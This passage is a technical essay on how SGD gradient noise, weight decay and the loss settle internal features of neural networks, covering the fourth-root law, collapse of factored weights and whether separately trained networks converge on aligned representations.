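The two terms change in opposite directions as s grows. A large s strengthens the signal that reaches the second layer, which enlarges that layer's gradients. When s is small, the second layer has to amplify the signal, and this also amplifies the label error passed back to the first layer. This second effect is larger when the output is noisier, so s is larger where λ is larger.

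For two outputs with noise variances 1.9 and 0.1, the first layer should stretch their directions by 1.17 and 0.56, and the second should undo this with factors of 0.85 and 1.78. The bracket is then 3.39, compared with 4 at the zero-weight solution, so the gradient noise is 15% weaker. But the trace of the Hessian is 40% higher, according to a formula in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026).

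Arditi and colleagues tested the law with 16 inputs. The singular values followed the fourth roots closely in all five runs. They then tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with noise variances that differed by up to a factor of 100. The average relative error in G was between 0.005 and 0.048, whereas the zero-weight solution would have an error of 0.585. In networks with three to five layers, only the first and last layers reflected the differences in noise, as the theory predicts. Each layer in between stretched all directions equally.

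The law does not fix the rotation of the hidden signals. If M₁ satisfies the law, so does UM₁ for any rotation U, because rotating these signals does not change the length of any gradient. With equal noise on all outputs, 16 runs of two million steps each ended with M₁ close to a rotation, but not close to the identity. The rotations still depended on the starting weights, since runs that started near the identity ended with smaller rotations, and larger initial weights gave a wider range of rotations. The solutions also form two unconnected sets, depending on whether M₁ includes a reflection, and early training determines which set a run reaches.

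Weight decay settles the rotation, because it pulls W₁ and W₂ towards zero and so pulls both effective layers towards the identity. It also changes the stretches. With decay of strength γ and κ = ηd/B, each stretch s solves

(γ + κ)s⁴ − γs³ + γs − (γ + κλ) = 0.

If γ equals κ, the stretches in the example become 1.12 and 0.80 instead of 1.17 and 0.56. They never quite reach 1, however strong the decay. The measured singular values also agreed with this equation, so weight decay and noise together can determine a feature that neither would produce alone.

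### Why factored weights go to zero

Arditi and colleagues then replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB of two trainable matrices and trained without weight decay. The network could still compute the same functions, but SGD sent the weights to zero.

If g is the gradient for W, the gradient for A is gBᵀ and the gradient for B is Aᵀg. When A and B are both zero, so are their gradients on every example, however noisy the labels are. The entropic term is then zero, its lowest possible value, and Arditi and colleagues prove that no other solution makes it zero. With unfactored weights, label noise still produces gradients at W = 0.

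With a single input, an SGD step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, so it multiplies a + b by 1 − ηg and a − b by 1 + ηg. These random factors shrink a typical value towards zero, as they do for vanished units. The slope of the loss can't keep both layers from collapsing, because ab is positive in one and negative in the other, so a push that enlarges one layer shrinks the other.

In the experiment, the factored and unfactored networks started from the same nonzero solution and trained for 800,000 steps. Afterward, each unfactored layer still added a contribution to the signal 0.91 to 1.20 times the size of the input, compared with 0.0016 times in the factored network. ReLU networks gave a similar result (0.80 to 0.87 unfactored, about 0.003 factored), although the theory doesn't cover them.

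Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, use the same effect deliberately. To make a linear model prefer weights of 1 and −1, they write each weight as

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

and train u and v. Every step multiplies u by 1 − 3ηvg, where g is now the gradient for w, so under suitable conditions noise drives u to zero. After that, v stops moving at 1 and −1, where w has the same values. When they used the model to recover interactions between magnetic spins, it did as well as one with a tuned penalty for other values. Here the data allow several values of w, so the noise helps to choose the function as well as its internal form.

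### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

If noise brings internal features to the same values in every run, separately trained networks should resemble each other. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that larger models converge on similar representations, even when one is trained on images and the other on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) lists their three explanations: fewer representations suit a model that performs many tasks, bigger models can reach a shared representation more easily, and deep networks tend toward simple fits to the data.

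Ziyin, Xu and Chuang propose a different cause. They consider linear layers placed between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, A and B, can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each can receive the inputs through its own invertible transformation. Two hidden layers count as aligned if the scalar product between the representations of any two inputs is the same in both, up to one constant factor. One representation is then a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

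The theorem states that every hidden layer of A is aligned with every hidden layer of B at the minimum of the entropic loss, without weight decay and as the learning rate goes to zero. But most solutions with the same training loss are not aligned, because inserting an invertible matrix T and its inverse between two layers changes the scalar products unless T is a rotation times a constant.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, set out the proof in detail:

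1. As on any rescaling orbit, only one amount of stretch between two neighbouring layers minimizes the entropic term. At that point the gradient noise of the two layers balances in every direction.
2. At a solution, the prediction error is label noise that doesn't depend on the input. The balance therefore makes the covariance of the hidden signals proportional to that of the gradients passing back through the same layer.
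3. The product of all the layers must also compute the target, a matrix V. Together with the balance, this leaves one possible representation up to rotation and scale:

h(x) = c·R·√S·E·Σ_x^(−½)·x.

Here Σ_x is the covariance of the untransformed inputs x, R is an arbitrary rotation and c is a constant. S contains the singular values of √Σ·V·√Σ_x, and E contains the corresponding input directions. The fixed matrices, the transformation of the inputs and the position of the layer affect the formula only through c and R. In the identity task, V and Σ_x are the identity, so the formula reduces to the fourth-root law.

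### What weight decay does to alignment

With weight decay and no noise, the hidden representation still depends on how the inputs are transformed. In the simplest case, a two-layer network receives Zx, where Z stretches the inputs, and learns to output x. Its hidden representation is then √Z·x, up to rotation. If one input is multiplied by 100 for network B but not for network A, that input's contribution is ten times as large in B's hidden layer as in A's, so the two representations are no longer aligned.

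In tests on two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, Ziyin and colleagues found that strong weight decay destroyed alignment between networks trained on differently transformed inputs. If the networks had received the same inputs and had the same depth, weight decay alone would have aligned their corresponding layers, because Z would be the same for both. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' result that minimizing the weight norm fixes everything about the hidden representations except rotations and reflections. So when two networks trained on the same data align, we can't tell from the alignment whether noise or weight decay caused it.

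Batch size made little difference to alignment in the same tests. The theory predicts this for the end point, because the strength of the noise affects how fast the weights reach the minimum of the entropic term but not where that minimum is. However, batch size would also make little difference if noise did not affect alignment at all.

In another experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on MNIST, one of them on images scrambled by a random matrix. Every pair of hidden layers became aligned, both with linear layers and with tanh units. But the networks were trained with Adam for only five epochs at a learning rate η of 0.0001. That is at most 300,000 steps, far fewer than the 1/η² = 100 million that noise-induced flow would typically need, ignoring constant factors, so the alignment may have arisen mostly while the loss was still falling.

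### Evidence from vision transformers

Ziyin and colleagues also compared two pairs of vision transformers that others had trained on ImageNet. The models in one pair had 86 million and about 300 million weights, and those in the other had 304 million and 633 million. Both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers were clearly aligned between models, the later layers more strongly than the first. Layers were aligned slightly better with other layers in the same model than with layers in the other model.

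They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' scalar products over a set of images and gives 1 for perfect alignment. They used 300 images, which is few for such wide layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA doesn't fall to zero for unrelated representations when layers are wide relative to the number of samples. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 independent units with equal variance would score about 0.77 on 300 images. Units in real networks are strongly correlated, which lowers this baseline, but the scores are hard to interpret without measuring it.

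Gröger and colleagues obtained a baseline by shuffling the images in one model, so that the pairs no longer matched. They also corrected for the bias that arises because deeper models offer more pairs of layers, which raises the score of the best-matching pair by chance. These corrections removed most of the convergence that earlier studies had found with global measures such as CKA. Image and text models still had similar sets of close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. The alignment theorem predicts matching distances as well, so the remaining evidence supports a weaker claim than the theorem.

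Even without corrections, real models are far from perfectly aligned. Ziyin and Chuang quote a CKA of around 0.2 from the original study of the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original study found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same kind of data.

### Shared data as the explanation

Networks trained on similar data for similar tasks may develop similar representations simply because the task requires them. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an exact version of this argument. Consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), each possible answer y into a vector g(y), and give y a probability proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities, then

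f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every input and answer, where y₀ is any fixed answer. If the answers are diverse enough for the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to cover every dimension of the representation, one can solve for f(x). The result is f(x) = A·f′(x), with the same matrix A for all inputs. The loss therefore fixes the last hidden representation up to a linear transformation, without any help from noise.

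*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to intermediate layers, where it holds only approximately, and finds near-agreement in existing pretrained models. The degree of agreement depends on regularization and other training settings. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews similar theorems for several training objectives. In these theorems, the convergence occurs at the best solution for the objective, given suitable assumptions about how the data arise.

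A linear transformation can still stretch some directions a hundredfold and shrink others, so this explanation leaves lengths and angles undetermined. Noise or weight decay could fix them, while the loss would fix which information the layer contains and the rotation would remain arbitrary. To show that noise matters, one therefore has to show that models agree in lengths and angles more closely than a linear relationship between them implies. The corrected comparisons between image and text models provide little evidence of such agreement.

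Data also affect alignment. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that more capable language models still align better with vision models, provided that the image captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models align much less with each other than models of the same kind of data do. This is consistent with Ziyin and Chuang's theory, in which features available to only one network break perfect alignment. The theory also predicts that transforming the labels should break alignment, while transforming the inputs should not. Testing that prediction would help to separate the explanations, but nobody had tested it when Ziyin and Chuang published it.

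### Does SGD reach the minimum of the entropic loss?

The fourth-root law and the alignment theorem both describe minima of the entropic loss. Neither proves that SGD converges to these minima, and in some cases it doesn't.

The valley L = ½h(y)x² shows how the method can fail. Suppose the noise across the valley has the same variance s² everywhere. The entropic term is then constant along the floor and predicts no movement, but SGD moves y by −η²s²h′/(4h) per step, towards lower curvature. The entropic loss leaves out this movement because it uses only the noise on the floor, not the slope along the valley at the points on either side where the noise pushes the weights. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, as it is with equal label noise, the two calculations agree.

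Arditi and colleagues found that SGD ended noticeably away from the predicted solution in the identity task itself when they gave the two inputs unequal variances and rotated their main directions 45 degrees from those of the label noise. Smaller learning rates didn't remove the error, even in runs of 6.4 million steps, and the error grew as the variances became more unequal. They have no explanation for it. The alignment theorem allows inputs and noise with any orientation, so SGD may miss perfect alignment even in the linear networks that the theorem covers.

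A large learning rate can also keep the weights from reaching the aligned solution, because that solution can be very sharp and SGD can't settle where the curvature exceeds its stability limit. The proof requires prediction errors to be independent of the input, which they won't be if the network fits some examples better than others.

Most exact results concern linear networks, and evidence from larger networks can often be explained in other ways. In a ResNet-18, for instance, Ziyin and colleagues saw the gradients grow after the learning rate dropped, and they argue that only the entropic loss can explain this. But that network had normalization layers and was trained with weight decay, so its weights shrink after such a drop, and smaller weights alone enlarge the gradients.

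### Telling the four cases apart

The most direct test changes the noise and keeps the target function the same. When Xu and colleagues made the label noise more uneven across outputs, training ended at points where the loss was sharper. This happened in linear, fully connected and recurrent networks and in transformers. In a linear network, they also switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent while the curvature was rising, and the rise stopped. A slope in the loss or weight decay would have kept the weights moving after the switch. Changing only the noise is harder with classifiers, because noisier labels usually change the probabilities that the network should learn.

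Reparametrizing the weights, as in the factored network, shows whether the loss alone fixed a feature. If the feature changes even though the network can still compute the same functions, something besides the loss helped fix it. The cause could be noise, but it could also be weight decay or the path of gradient descent, since reparametrizing changes the effects of both. Arditi and colleagues ruled out weight decay by training without it, and the path of gradient descent by starting at a solution.

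Repeating a run with different random seeds shows which features vary from run to run, but features that agree across seeds may only reflect how the runs were initialized. For example, layers that start balanced can end up balanced in every run, even without noise. It is better to start some runs with layers whose weights differ greatly in size. Xu and colleagues did something similar with a deep linear network, and SGD reached the same curvature from initial weights of very different sizes.

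One can also disturb a trained network and continue training. Stretch the hidden signals, undo the stretch in the next layer, and see whether the stretch disappears. Then do the same with a rotation. The four cases should behave differently:

| What settled the feature | Different starting weights | Different noise, same target | After a push along the solution manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | Same value | Same value | The push can't change it |
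| Weight decay | Same value | Little change if decay dominates | Returns, even without noise |
| Gradient noise | Same value | New value | Returns only if noise continues |
| Nothing | Different values | No consistent change | Stays there or wanders |

The run after the push has to be long enough, because in a short run both stretches and rotations can appear not to move. A stretch takes on the order of 1/η² steps to relax under noise, and a rotation takes about 1/η³ steps to wander far. In Kim's experiment with unbalanced query and key matrices, AdamW didn't correct the imbalance in time, so over a run of that length even a stretch can look as if nothing fixes it.
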